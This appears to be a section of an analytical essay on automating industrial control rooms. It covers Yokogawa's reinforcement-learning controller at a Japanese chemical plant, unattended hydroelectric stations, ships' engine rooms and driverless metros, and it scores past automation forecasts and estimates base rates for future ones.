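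A model-based controller searches for the best settings while the plant runs, whereas the reinforcement-learning program does most of its searching beforehand and then applies the rule it learned. It still depends on a model, because it learns from a simulator and would learn the wrong rule if the simulator behaved differently from the real column.

The engineers therefore checked the program's choices against past and live data from the plant, and asked experienced operators whether the choices were satisfactory. They trained the program further if its behaviour was hard to explain or its energy benefit was unclear. For the next six months, the program only recommended valve positions, and operators reviewed them and typed in the ones they accepted. In 1959, Phister had suggested a similar trial period, but expected it to last days or weeks.

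The team let the program control the valves directly only after this. Yoshiro Sakura, a manager at the company that now owns the plant, said that "the AI model was never the only safety barrier." Fixed rules limited what the program could do, and the plant kept its alarms, its emergency shutdown and its interlocks, which block unsafe actions. Operators could stop the program and return to conventional control.

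### From a 35-day trial to routine use

The trial of direct control lasted 840 hours, from 17 January to 21 February 2022. Operators making one round every 15 minutes would have adjusted the valves about 3,360 times in that period. According to Sakura, they never had to take over, and every batch met its specification. But they found the program unnerving, and during the trial several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop it, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of.

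The plant belonged to the chemical company JSR during the trial and passed to ENEOS Materials that April. The new owner continued the test after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced in March 2023 that the program would be used permanently. It had kept working while outdoor temperatures varied by about 40°C and the plant was modified, and had used 40% less steam than manual control. By 2026 it had been in use for more than four years, and according to Sakura, the model had not caused any problems.

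The companies reported the 40% figure, which covers only the steam used to maintain the liquid level, not the whole plant's steam. It compares the program with operators turning two valves by hand, so it doesn't show how the program would compare with a model-based controller on a column where both work.

### Larger units and other countries

Other projects have applied machine learning to larger parts of a plant.

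| Site | What the software handles | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Yokkaichi, Japan (ENEOS Materials) | Two valves on one column | In use since January 2022 |
| Kawasaki, Japan (ENEOS) | A butadiene extraction unit, with 363 sensors and 9 valves | In use since January 2023 |
| Kawasaki, Japan (ENEOS) | A crude oil distillation unit, with 930 sensors and 13 valves | In use since January 2024 |
| Fadhili, Saudi Arabia (Aramco) | Removal of acid gases from natural gas | Announced October 2025 |
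| Ruwais, United Arab Emirates (Borouge) | Abnormal situations in a petrochemical plant | Proof of concept in June 2026 |

ENEOS, the oil company whose group includes ENEOS Materials, developed the Kawasaki systems with Preferred Networks, a Japanese AI company. Preferred Networks' *ENEOS and PFN Succeed in Autonomous Operation of Petrochemical Plant* (2021) describes the initial two-day trial. After more than a year of further work, the butadiene system went into continuous use, and ENEOS (2023) called it more economical and efficient than manual operation.

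The crude oil unit is a more impressive case. It processes the refinery's incoming oil, and switching between crudes disrupts its operation. According to ENEOS (2024), the software steadies the unit during these switches by adjusting all 13 valves at once. The company gives no figures for the improvement. It also doesn't say that the software uses reinforcement learning, so the Kawasaki units show that machine learning can run a large unit but are not evidence for Yokogawa's method. ENEOS planned to install the systems at its other refineries, but Kawasaki is still the only example of automated operation in ENEOS (2026). The plan for nine refineries mentioned there is for AI in maintenance.

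According to Yokogawa (2025), several coordinated reinforcement-learning programs directly control Fadhili's acid gas unit, which handles one stage in the treatment of natural gas. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) repeats the company's announcement, so it adds no independent evidence. The reported savings were initial results, and the evaluation was still under way.

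Honeywell, an American company that sells control systems, has made the boldest claims. Honeywell (2025) said its work with Borouge would give the petrochemical industry its first AI-driven control room built to run a plant at full scale. Honeywell (2026) announced a product that "brings autonomous control rooms into production", although the company had demonstrated a proof of concept at Ruwais and Borouge was still assessing whether to extend it. In several pilots, the software predicted alarms an average of 5 to 10 minutes ahead. Honeywell doesn't say how often it predicted alarms that never came, which matters to the operators who have to respond. The control rooms would still have operators, and Honeywell expects the product to widen each one's responsibilities.

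None of these companies says how many operators worked each shift before and after the switch to machine learning. At Yokkaichi, operators stayed on duty to monitor the column but had less work. Adjusting two valves is too small a part of the job for its automation to free a whole person. If each round of adjustments took two minutes (an invented figure), the program would save eight minutes an hour, or 13% of one operator's time. The companies are more worried about losing skill, since experienced operators are retiring and are hard to replace.

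### Forecasts for 2030

In September 2020, Yokogawa (2020) announced that 64% of respondents to a survey expected fully autonomous operations by 2030. The research firm Omdia had surveyed about 500 decision-makers in oil and gas, chemicals, power generation and other process industries that June and July. Yokogawa's *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy* (2020) defines Level 5, the top of its scale from 0, as completely autonomous operations integrated with the supply chain. In 2020, 1% of respondents put their companies at that level, and 19% expected to reach it by 2023. Better staffing levels were among the top four priorities for 22% of respondents. Yokogawa sells the control systems, AI and consulting that a company would need to move up this scale.

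Omdia's follow-up survey of 534 people at 390 companies in September 2021 suggests that many managers had something less than full autonomy in mind. Yokogawa's *The Acceleration of Industrial Autonomy and Its Impact on Sustainable Manufacturing* reports that 58% took autonomy to mean extensive automation that also assists people, while 29% took it to mean a system that governs itself with little or no human intervention. Just over half said their companies were already expanding "industrial autonomy" across several sites or business functions. Six months later, Yokogawa described a program that controlled two valves as a world first, so most of these companies must have been counting much simpler systems.

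The follow-up also covered eight jobs, including control room operator. On average, 6% of respondents expected autonomy to reduce or eliminate the need for a given job. Yokogawa's report incorrectly says this means 6% of the roles will disappear, and concludes that fears of job losses are unfounded.

Schneider Electric, another supplier of industrial automation, published a survey of 400 energy and chemical executives in 12 countries in March 2026. One of its executives said that organisations "already report operating at 70% autonomy" and plan to reach 80% by 2030. These percentages come from dividing ratings on a five-level scale by five. Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* reports that the average company rated itself at 3.52 and hoped to reach 4.02. A plant at Level 1 would therefore count as 20% autonomous, and the 70% figure doesn't mean that machines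 do 70% of the work. Even at the 2030 target, people would oversee the systems and correct them when needed. According to the article's headline, however, the executives expect half of their sectors to be fully automated by 2030.

Answers also varied widely around the averages. According to Gear Technology India, 31% of respondents worldwide described themselves as "fully autonomous", but only 8% did in the UK. If that 31% put themselves at Level 5, the other 69% averaged about Level 2.9. The 31% figure is hard to reconcile with the deployments that vendors advertise as firsts, the largest of which covers a single refinery unit.

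On a strict reading, the first part of the 2020 forecast has already failed. Almost a fifth of respondents expected completely autonomous operations by 2023, the year Yokogawa announced the first permanent use of reinforcement learning to control a plant directly. The forecast for 2030 could still come true, but by late 2026 none of the projects in the table had reached Level 5.

For the 64% to be right, about two-thirds of comparable companies would have to run their main operations at Level 5 in 2030. A convincing example would be a plant that software runs for a full year, including a start-up, a shutdown and some equipment failures, with nobody on duty to decide or intervene. Schneider's forecast is much easier to meet, because it needs only an average of 4.02 in a repeat survey, which could happen without any company changing its shifts.

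### How this differs from earlier automation

At Port Arthur the computer gave setpoints to other controllers, and direct digital control mostly replaced one machine with another. The Yokkaichi program took over work that people were still doing because conventional controllers couldn't. The plant's operators say that it can move both valves at once, which a person cannot, and that they learn new techniques by watching it. Experienced operators used to be needed to steady a column when the weather changed, or a crude unit when the oil changed. Software now does this at these sites, which gives some support to the claim that this wave is different.

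The engineering is still slow. The Yokkaichi project took 18 months, from August 2020 to the end of the trial, to automate two valves. Smith found in 1970 that building plant models was similarly slow. A company repeating this on a different column will need a suitable simulator and reward function, and time for its operators to review the results.

The published results also come only from units that were already running, not from startups. If something goes wrong at Yokkaichi, the operators plan to stop the program and return to conventional control. Yokogawa claims only that its AI can handle unfamiliar situations "to a certain extent". A false level reading like the one at Texas City could mislead a machine-learning program as easily as a conventional controller, unless engineers had trained it to check other instruments.

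Four years without trouble is good evidence that the program can handle everyday disturbances, but weak evidence that it can handle rare ones. A fault that occurs on average once in ten years has about a two-in-three chance of not occurring in four. If it does occur and the operators switch the program off, they will have to go back to adjusting the two valves by hand every 15 minutes, after years with little practice.

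## Control rooms that did lose their operators

A small hydroelectric station at Cedar Rapids, Iowa, was running without operators of its own more than a century before the program at Yokkaichi, which runs two valves while operators watch. *The automatic hydroelectric plant* (Drabelle and Bonnett, 1918) called the station a radical advance in eliminating operators' wages "without sacrificing complete control". Ships' engine rooms and city metros later lost staff who had once seemed essential, although someone nearly always kept watch from elsewhere.

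### Hydroelectric stations

The Cedar Rapids station had three generators of 400 kilowatts each. Its owner also ran a much larger steam station. A generator started when the pond reached the right height and tripped a float switch, or when somebody in the steam station pressed a button. Relays and a motor-driven drum then carried out the steps in order:

1. A motor started the exciter, which supplies current to the generator's magnets. The relays would not connect the generator until the exciter reached its normal voltage.
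2. Another motor partly opened the gates that let water into the turbine, which came up to roughly normal speed.
3. The relays connected the generator to the grid with its magnets off, through a coil that limited the surge of current. They applied a weak magnetic field, raised it to full strength and bypassed the coil.
4. The gates opened fully.

All this took about 40 seconds and required no computer, whereas starting a steam unit could take hours. The station had no governors, the devices that hold a turbine's speed steady, presumably because the steam station's bigger generators kept the whole system at the right speed.

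Water turbines suited running without operators because they have no boiler to warm up and no flame to watch. Closing the gates cuts off the energy, and nothing keeps heating up afterwards. The river keeps flowing, so the dam still has to let the water past, but the pond behind it usually fills slowly enough for somebody to drive out and deal with it.

Small stations also had the most to gain from running without operators. As with small reactors, a full crew's wages add far more to the price of electricity when a station produces little of it.

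By the mid-1920s Westinghouse had standard equipment for automatic hydroelectric stations. One of its engineers, Smith (1926), illustrated it in *Automatic and supervisory control of hydroelectric generating stations* with examples of plants with one and several generators. In the published discussion, *Automatic and supervisory control of hydroelectric stations* (1926), an engineer named Gerrie described running two plants of this kind in Ontario. In Japan, Mita (1953) reported that remote control was widely used and that Hitachi had supplied it to eight power stations and substations since the war. A few wires linked each site to the station that controlled it, and the savings more than covered the extra cost of installation.

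Other owners adopted remote control later. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a US government utility, staffed its first eight hydroelectric stations with both electrical and hydraulic operators. According to *The history and philosophy of supervisory control of TVA hydro plants* (Herndon and Hewit, 1976), TVA tried remote control at two single-generator plants and then decided, for economic reasons, that new stations would either use remote control or need only electrical operators. It planned to convert its existing stations as well. A few years later, GAO's *Increased Productivity Can Lead To Lower Costs At Federal Hydroelectric Plants* compared a group of federal stations with similar private ones. It found that the federal stations could have saved at least $11.7 million a year by running as efficiently as the private ones, and urged more automation and remote control.

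Digital controls made it easier for one person to run several plants. Utilities at first scoffed at replacing a trusted governor with a small computer, according to NS Energy, but such controls are now common. Even so, Russia opened its first remote control centre for a chain of hydroelectric stations only in 2026, www1.ru (2026) reports. Operators there start and stop the machines at three stations with a combined capacity of 55.4 megawatts.

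Remote control therefore took about 35 years to spread from Cedar Rapids to extensive use in one country, and it was still reaching new places after a century. Drabelle and Bonnett described a working plant, so there is no forecast to score.

Converting an old station could be much harder than building a new one. At Niagara, engineers first added sensors that sent oil, water and bearing temperature readings to the operator electronically, but the operator could not send commands back. Remote control came later, and Niagara Parks' *Automation* recounts that it proved far more complicated than anyone had expected. Each generator had quirks that people could predict by touch and hearing slightly better than a computer could. Replacing complex equipment such as the oil-filled circuit breakers would have cost millions of dollars, so the owners left some of it alone. Nobody lost a job directly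 to automation, but the owners did not replace everyone who retired.

Dy Liacco, Mowrey and Villena (1983) argued in *Advanced Technology for the Control of an Unattended, Hydro Power Plant* that the basic problem of an unattended plant is to summon a person only when there is a definite need. They argued that a second computer, which attended plants usually have in case the first fails, does not solve this problem.

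### Ships' engine rooms

In the 1960s, an ocean-going American steamship had three people on watch in its engine and boiler rooms at all times: an engineer, an oiler, and a fireman who tended the boilers. Each worked four hours and then had eight off, so the ship carried nine people to fill these three jobs, according to the National Academies' *Crew Size and Maritime Safety*.

In 1961 Westinghouse Engineer published a forecast by Stillwagon, a Westinghouse engineer, that a computer would eventually run a ship's whole engine room. Automatic regulators already controlled much of the machinery, but the crew still worked the main turbine by hand, turning large wheels. Moving that control to the bridge would remove their last full-time task. Stillwagon also wanted a single officer on the bridge to act as lookout, helmsman and navigator, except in port or heavy traffic. Stillwagon expected gradual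 change and named no year.

Ships' engine rooms lost their watchkeepers in stages. In 1964, automatic boiler controls let American ships sail without firemen. In the early 1970s, centralised controls freed the oilers from watchkeeping and left one engineer on watch alone. During the same decade, American owners began to buy slow-running diesel engines with monitoring good enough for the engineer to leave as well. *The Periodically Unattended Engine Room on the TT Thorshammer* describes a steam-turbine tanker that also qualified to run with its engine room periodically unattended.

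Europe and Japan moved faster, at first because they could not find enough seafarers. When shipping slumped in the mid-1970s, owners became more interested in cutting costs. According to the National Academies' *Manning of Merchant Vessels in Northwest Europe and Japan*, unions cooperated to save some of the jobs, because owners could otherwise register their ships abroad and hire cheaper crews.

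The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, set out the safety conditions early. IMO's *Recommendation on Safety Measures for Periodically Unattended Machinery Spaces of Cargo Ships* (1971) counts an engine room as unattended when equipment has to make up for a watchkeeper who can no longer see, smell, touch or hear the machinery. These are the senses that Niagara's engineers had trouble replacing. The main conditions are:

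- Detectors warn of fire and flooding, and alarms sound on the bridge and in the engineers' quarters.
- The bridge can control the propeller and stop the main engine.
- A serious fault, such as a loss of lubricating oil, shuts down the affected machinery automatically.
- If the remote control fails, the propeller keeps its last speed and direction until somebody takes over locally.
- Qualified people are available to answer alarms, and the ship carries enough crew to return to normal watches.

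The bridge must also be able to override an automatic shutdown of the main engine in an emergency, because a ship drifting towards rocks may need to run a damaged engine for a few more minutes to steer clear. Lipták wanted the opposite rule for nuclear plants, which have no such need.

International treaty rules on unattended engine rooms took effect on 1 September 1984, according to the US Coast Guard's *Navigation and Vessel Inspection Circular No. 6-84* (1984). Engineers still have a routine at the end of the working day, set out in a checklist in the International Chamber of Shipping's *Engine Room Procedures Guide*: check for active alarms, switch engine control to the bridge, inform the bridge, make sure everybody is out and lock the doors.

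How well the engineers sleep depends on how often alarms sound. The second National Academies review cites a study of 300 ships with unattended engine rooms that found one alarm every five days and one fault every ten, after a settling-in period. If alarms came at random at that rate, about 6% of eight-hour nights would have one. But Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025) reports that on ships designed to run with unattended engine rooms, alarms interrupted an average of about 63% of rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m.

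The tenfold difference between the two figures suggests that adding sensors has made Dy Liacco's problem worse. The figures are not directly comparable, though, because the recent research covers only 11 vessels, including cruise ships, and the studies may not have counted alarms in the same way. Some of the problem is fixable, as engineers on one cruise ship showed when they worked through the ten most frequent alarms and cut the total by 21% in a week. Riviera's *Engineroom alarms need dedicated standards* (2026) reports that the marine engineers' institute asked IMO in January 2026 for separate standards for engine-room alarms.

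Crews on American ships shrank from 45 people on a steamship of the 1960s to 21 on a typical ship by the late 1980s. By then a German design called the Ship of the Future had a crew of 14, and the most advanced Japanese ships had 11. Much of the reduction came from changes other than automation, including cargo containers, longer-lasting paint and prepackaged meals. In the engine room, automation mainly moved engineers from watchkeeping to daytime maintenance.

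Stillwagon's forecast for the engine-room watch therefore came mostly true within about 15 years, although a qualified engineer, who sleeps a few decks above the engine room, is still responsible for answering the alarm. The forecast for the bridge had come partly true by the late 1980s, when the newest ships could do without a helmsman and, in good visibility, without a separate lookout. Stillwagon also expected smaller crews but gave no number.

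### Driverless metros

Railway engineers have a scale of their own, the grades of automation.

| Grade | Who runs the train |
|---|---|
| 1 | A driver, with equipment that can stop the train after a mistake |
| 2 | The train drives itself between stations, with a driver in the cab |
| 3 | No driver, but an attendant on board does a necessary job, such as closing the doors |
| 4 | The train needs nobody on board |

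London's Victoria line has run trains at the second grade of automation since 1968. The first lines at the fourth grade, which are driverless, opened in the early 1980s in Kobe, Japan, and Lille, France. Only 13 cities had a driverless line in 2000, but 60 did by the end of 2023, according to *Global Metro Figures 2024* (2025), a survey by UITP, the International Association of Public Transport. Although the technology was well proven by then, driverless lines made up only 14% of the world's 831 metro lines, or about 116, and 11% of their total length.

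New lines account for much of the growth, since a city that builds one can design the trains, signals and platforms together. Old lines can be automated too. RATP's *Metro and RER* reports that the Paris operator fully automated line 1, which is over a century old, in 2012 without a major interruption to traffic.

UITP has made forecasts with dates, which is rare in this field. When there were 53 driverless lines in 36 cities, it predicted 2,200 kilometres of automated metro by 2025, according to International Railway Journal's *UITP forecasts 2200km of automated metros by 2025*. UITP counted 2,279 kilometres worldwide at the end of 2023, so the forecast came true early. UITP's *World Report Metro Automation 2018* (2018) forecast that the length would triple from just over 1,000 kilometres by 2022 if every confirmed project kept to its plan, but it only doubled, to 2,012 kilometres.

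Both scores depend on what counts as a metro. A study by UITP and the consultants Roland Berger put the 2023 total at only 1,686 kilometres and forecast more than 3,400 by 2030, according to Trackopedia's *Automated metro lines could double in length by 2030*. By that count, the total in 2023 was still well short of the forecast for 2025. Railway PRO's *Study* reports that the operator RATP Dev also thinks the length could double by 2030, but from 2,300 kilometres to about 4,600. Choosing one count now would help anyone who wants to score these forecasts in 2030.

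*Impacts of Unattended Train Operations (UTO) on Productivity and Efficiency* used data from 23 lines and concluded that unattended trains could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%. The lines cost more to build, but two metros estimated a return of 10% to 15% a year on the investment. Community of Metros' *Research* found that some lines at the fourth grade of automation still have an attendant on every train, for reasons such as customer service, so their operators get only part of the saving.

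Automation removed drivers, who had never worked in the control room. If a door jams or a passenger falls ill on a driverless train, a controller may have to notice it on a camera, speak to the passengers and send somebody to help. A driver would have done some of this on the spot. Automation therefore gave the control room more work and moved immediate responsibility for a train in trouble from the driver to the controllers. The reported cut of 30% to 70% does not include a separate figure for the control room, so it does not show whether the number of controllers rose or fell.

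### Gas-fired stations and offshore platforms

Gas turbines share some advantages of water turbines. They start quickly, and closing a fuel valve stops them. Skooglund and Squires noted that some already ran unattended in 1961. Emerson's *Remote Operations*, a vendor's page, describes a North American utility that is putting 4,000 megawatts of gas-fired stations, which run mainly when demand is high, on a single control and monitoring system. This is evidence of pooling, but Emerson does not give the number of operators before or after the change.

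Similarly, oil and gas companies leave simple offshore platforms without a crew between maintenance visits and control them from a larger platform or from land. If something goes wrong, the usual response is to close the valves on the wells and wait for a crew.

### Five features

Five features help to explain why these places could do without people on the spot. The ratings in the table are judgements.

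| Feature | Hydroelectric stations | Ships' engine rooms | Driverless metros | Gas-fired stations and simple platforms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping quickly makes it safe | Yes, though the river keeps flowing | Partly, since the ship may drift | Usually, though passengers may need help | Yes |
| Few types of disturbance | Yes | Partly | Yes, apart from passengers | Mostly |
| Closed environment | Mostly | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
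| One owner keeps the savings | Yes | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Rules allow remote supervision | Yes | Yes, with crew on call | Yes | Yes |

The effect of rules on crew size is the best supported, because the same German Ship of the Future carried 14 people under the German flag and 21 under the American flag. American law still divided engine and deck crews into separate departments and three watches, although most engine-room staff no longer stood watches. Labour contracts also contributed to the difference, so the law does not explain all seven extra people.

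GAO's comparison is weaker evidence that it matters who keeps the savings. Private owners, who keep what they save, ran their stations more cheaply than the government did. But the auditors compared selected groups of plants, and a public agency can have other reasons to keep staff on site.

Engine rooms do worst on the first two features, and they are also where people stayed closest to the machinery. An engineer can reach it in minutes, which partly makes up for the fact that stopping it is not always safe. In the steam power stations of the 1960s, by contrast, cutting off the fuel stopped a boiler's fire, and each site was enclosed and owned by one utility, but the plant could go wrong in a great many ways.

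A list drawn from successes cannot show that every feature is necessary, but it does lead to some predictions that can be checked elsewhere. SLOWPOKE-2, the small research reactor, fits all five features well. A robotaxi can usually stop, but it works in open streets.

### Where the operators went

None of these cases is a fully automated control room, because somebody is always on duty or on call. Supervising Cedar Rapids cost almost nothing only because the steam station already had operators who could press the button.

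Water Power Magazine's *Beyond automation* estimates the savings from remotely operating a group of American hydroelectric plants with five operators each. The figures imply six plants, or 30 operators. Under one plan, each plant would keep two operators and a remote centre would have a staff of 12 (ten operators, a supervisor and a support engineer), for a total of 24 people. This would cut annual operating costs by 14.5%. Under the other, the centre would have the same 12 staff, but the plants would have no operators, and maintenance staff would learn to do the local work. This would cut costs by 36%. Under either plan, the new equipment would pay for itself in about two to five years.

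Ten full-time operators are enough to keep about two on duty at any hour. Whether two are enough depends on how often the plants need help at the same time. Suppose each of the six needs an operator's full attention 5% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that at least three need it at once is:

1 − 0.95⁶ − 6 × 0.05 × 0.95⁵ − 15 × 0.05² × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.2%

Two operators would then be too few for about 20 hours a year. But the plants are not independent if they are on the same river or feed the same grid. A flood could affect all six in one night, and the utility would need a way to get more people to the controls.

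## How the forecasts scored side by side

No forecast for any of these industries, from refineries to metros, has yet been followed by an unsupervised control room. The table scores the forecasts on the four questions about task, date, staffing and legal responsibility. A dash means the forecaster made no prediction on that question, and "untested" means the system never entered commercial service. The last six forecasts are still open. The table omits recommendations and very recent remarks. Many scores are judgements, and a strict reader might change some from "partly" to "no".

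| Forecaster | Prediction | By | Task | On time | Staffing | Responsibility moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phister, 1959 | A computer on every unit of a modern refinery, with operators supervising | About 1969 | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| Thompson-Ramo-Wooldridge, undated | Push-button start of a steam power station | — | Partly | — | — | No |
| Skooglund and Squires, 1961 | Steam stations with no on-shift operators | — | Partly | — | Not by 1988 | No |
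| Stillwagon, 1961 | A computer runs a ship's engine room, and crews shrink | — | Partly | — | Yes | Partly |
| FAA, 1985 | Computers keep aircraft apart between airports | 2000 | No | No | Untested | No |
| IAEA staff, 1985 | Computers support nuclear operators | — | Yes | — | — | No |
| AECL, 1988 | Heating reactors without an operator in constant attendance | Early 1990s | Untested | No | Untested | No |
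| Uhrig, 1989 | Automation of most nuclear plant functions | — | Partly | — | — | No |
| IAEA, 1992 | More automation, with operators as "situation managers" | — | Yes | — | Yes | No |
| SESAR, mid-2000s | Three times the air traffic capacity in Europe | 2020 | — | No | — | No |
| Moslehi and Kumar, 2006 | A self-healing grid | — | Partly | — | — | No |
| NextGen planners, 2007 | Computers do much of the work of separating aircraft | 2025 | No | No | — | No |
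| UITP, undated | 2,200 km of driverless metro | 2025 | Yes | Yes | — | No |
| UITP, 2018 | Driverless metros triple in length | 2022 | Partly | No | — | No |
| 19% of managers in Yokogawa's survey, 2020 | Completely autonomous operations | 2023 | No | No | — | No |
| March-Leuba and colleagues, 2002 | More automation in nuclear plants | 2100 | Open | Open | — | Open |
| 64% of managers in Yokogawa's survey, 2020 | Fully autonomous operations | 2030 | Open | Open | — | Open |
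| NuScale, approved 2021 | Three operators for 12 reactors | — | — | — | Open | Open |
| Marot and colleagues, 2022 | Automated tools do most real-time grid work | From 2030 | Open | Open | — | Open |
| European master plan, 2024 | Highly automated air traffic control under human supervision | 2045 | Open | Open | — | Open |
| Schneider Electric's survey, 2026 | "80% autonomy" | 2030 | Open | Open | — | Open |

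### Tasks, staffing and dates

Thirteen of the 15 settled forecasts have a score for the task. Three were right, seven were partly right and three were wrong. The two IAEA forecasts did well partly because they were modest.

Only six forecasts dealt with staffing. Phister and the IAEA correctly predicted that operators would stay. The other four predicted smaller staffs. Stillwagon's came true, though partly for reasons other than automation. Skooglund and Squires's had not come true by 1988, and the FAA's and AECL's remain untested.

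Eight of the settled forecasts gave a date. Only UITP's forecast of 2,200 kilometres of driverless metro came true on time, and only by UITP's own count. Most of the events in the other seven have still not happened, so it is hard to say how far off those forecasts were. The three oldest dated forecasts have each missed by at least as long as the forecaster allowed. Phister allowed ten years, for example, and after about twenty most American refineries still had no control computer. The FAA allowed 15 years for AERA 3 and is now 26 years past the date.

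Public bodies set four of the eight dates and missed them all. Of the five forecasts that came from vendors or appeared in their magazines, only Phister's gave a date, so the other four could not be late. Outside reviewers did better than either group. In 1982, for example, OTA doubted AERA's schedule, its savings and the traffic forecast behind it. But a reviewer who always predicted delay would also do well in this table, and would have been wrong about engine rooms.

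The forecasters who deserve the most credit expected both more automation and continued human supervision. Phister did so at the start, in 1959. In air traffic control, Del Balzo in 1977 and Lipps and Swedish in 1983 were similarly cautious, although all three worked on the automation or for the agency that wanted it.

### The RAND survey of 1964

*Report on a Long-Range Forecasting Study* (Gordon and Helmer, 1964) asked experts about the next fifty years. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questionnaires separately, see a summary of the group's answers and then answer again. About 150 people were approached, and 82 answered at least one questionnaire. Just over half of the 82 worked for RAND or advised it. Each of the six panels went through four rounds. For each event, the experts estimated the year by which it had an even chance of happening.

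The automation panel's 25 events are listed in order of their median dates. The first was a tenfold increase in investment in computers for process control. Its median date must have been 1974 or earlier, because the median for the second event, "positive and predictive track on all aircraft" in air traffic control, was 1974. The middle half of the answers for that second event ran from 1970 to 1977. For widespread automatic decision-making by management, in industrial and national planning, the median was 1979. The middle half ran from 1977 to 1997, so a quarter of the answers were later than 1997.

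Investment in process control started from so little that it may well have grown tenfold even though most refineries still had no computer. The air traffic forecast was roughly right if it meant tracking, because by the early 1980s the en route centres' computers were matching radar signals to particular aircraft. If it meant predicting conflicts well ahead, it was too optimistic, because the FAA was still planning to introduce that in 1993. The management forecast was wrong. No government had handed national planning to a computer by 1979, and refinery computers mostly advised operators.

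RAND's own retrospective is more favorable. Bauman (2020), in *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?*, counts automatic language translators among the predictions that came true, but doesn't consider when they arrived, though the experts had expected them by 1984. Some changes came sooner than the survey predicted. The population panel expected about 8 billion people in 2100, and there were already 7.8 billion in 2020.

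The survey also measured how much the experts disagreed. If the median date for an event was x years away, the middle half of the answers typically ranged from two-thirds of x to five-thirds of x years away. For a forecast made in 1985 with a median date of 2000, that range would be 1995 to 2010. AERA 3 missed even the later date, though the range measures disagreement among experts, not forecast error.

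Feedback brought the experts' forecasts closer together. On the questions that the automation panel answered more than once, the range of the middle half of answers typically shrank by about a quarter. In *Delphi Assessment*, a critique that RAND published, Sackman (1974) doubted that such agreement meant much, arguing that the method pushed people towards the group's answer and that anonymity left nobody accountable for a bad forecast. Sackman also asked graduate students to put the 1964 events in order. Their rankings typically had a correlation of about 0.70 with the experts', where 1 would mean the same order. The students answered at least six years later and under loose conditions. The exercise is a reason to question the value of expertise here, but it doesn't measure accuracy, because the students could have shared the experts' mistakes.

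### Studies of old technology forecasts

A larger test comes from the 1967 book *The Year 2000*, in which the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations they thought very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, Albright (2002) had eight experts rate each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (one that made them wonder what the forecasters had been thinking). About 45% of the forecasts averaged 2 or lower, the threshold for counting as accurate.

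In *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, Muehlhauser (2016) argues that Kahn and Wiener were badly overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates, which is ambiguous. But they also gave a second list of "less likely" innovations, with odds as high as five to one in favour (83%), so they must have thought the innovations on the first list were more likely than that. Muehlhauser also points out that nobody had asked other experts about the same list in 1967, so we can't tell how hard the forecasts were.

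Albright found that forecasts about computers and communication were about 80% correct, far better than those in other fields. Counting partly right forecasts as correct, control-room forecasts did similarly well, with ten of the 13 that had a task score (77%) at least partly right. Only three (23%) were fully right. A forecast that a computer will run a power station alone is much more demanding than "pervasive business use of computers", one of the best-rated forecasts in Albright's study, which could come true without anyone leaving a job.

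*An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* (Fye et al., 2013) tested nine attributes of forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a statistically significant effect. Quantitative and shorter-range forecasts were more accurate. Most of the control-room forecasts relied on judgement and looked far ahead, or named no year.

Recent AI forecasts have a mixed record even over short periods. State of AI Report's *Predictions* (2026) grades the annual report's own forecasts for the following year. Of 59 forecasts from 2018 to 2024, 31 (53%) came true, eight came partly true and 20 failed. Of the ten from 2025, two (20%) came true and five came partly true. The forecasters deliberately choose unlikely events, so these rates are not directly comparable with Albright's 45%.

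### Weaknesses in the evidence

Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes how people who write about forecasting tend to choose examples that suit their argument, listing prescient forecasts to show that long-range forecasting works or famous failures to show that it doesn't. The few systematic studies it found all had serious limitations. The table here is probably skewed too, towards large public programmes, because they leave more records. AERA left plans, audits and a memoir, while a utility that quietly automated a substation may have left almost nothing.

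Vague wording makes scores less reliable. Baudin (2020) republished a Delphi forecast that full automation of complete manufacturing plants would be "a reality" by 1985, and one showcase factory might have been enough to satisfy it. In the last questionnaire of their 1964 survey, Gordon and Helmer added a note explaining what it meant for a machine to "comprehend" an intelligence test. The median date moved from 1995 to 1990, and the range of the middle half of the answers narrowed from 40 years to 16. The experts had also seen one another's views by then, so the new wording may not explain the whole change.

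Vendors' promotional claims can bias the record in either direction. Their ambitious forecasts add failures if the products disappoint, but their generous product descriptions can add successes that operators would not consider successes, as with Schneider Electric's figure of 70% autonomy.

### Calculating a base rate

Someone who wanted a single number from this record might use Laplace's rule of succession. The rule starts by treating every possible success rate p, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. The probability of n independent failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so each failure makes the low rates more credible. If all n trials have failed, the probability that the next one succeeds is the average of p, weighted by how well each value fits the failures:

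∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp ÷ ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1/(n + 2)

None of the 15 settled forecasts led to a control room with nobody on duty or on call, so Laplace's rule of succession gives the next one a 1/17 chance, or about 6%, of doing so.

That figure depends heavily on what counts as a trial. Most of the 15 forecasters never predicted an empty control room, so their forecasts could not have counted as successes. Perhaps only two came close to predicting one: Skooglund and Squires, and the managers who expected complete autonomy by 2023. With n = 2, the rule gives 25%. With no evidence, it gives 50%, which seems high for such a demanding event.

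A different definition of success changes the answer even more. With s successes in n trials, the rule becomes (s + 1)/(n + 2). If we count a forecast as successful when its task is at least partly automated, ten of the 13 succeeded, and the next has an 11/15, or 73%, chance of success. The same table gives 6% for one claim and 73% for another, though a headline might describe both in the same words.

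The forecasts are not independent either. Phister worked for the company that published the brochure about push-button power stations, and the other two forecasts from 1961 came from Westinghouse. AERA and NextGen involved the same agency and control rooms. The 15 forecasts cover only eight fields: refineries, steam power stations, ships, air traffic control, nuclear plants, grids, metros and the process industries in Yokogawa's survey. Counting each field once gives 10%, and even these fields share some vendors and methods.

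The rule also assumes that the chance of success is the same in every trial, but AI may change it. The program at Yokkaichi took over two valves that conventional controllers could not handle, so some old technical limits no longer hold. AI would matter less where a forecast failed for other reasons, as when AERA lost its computers.

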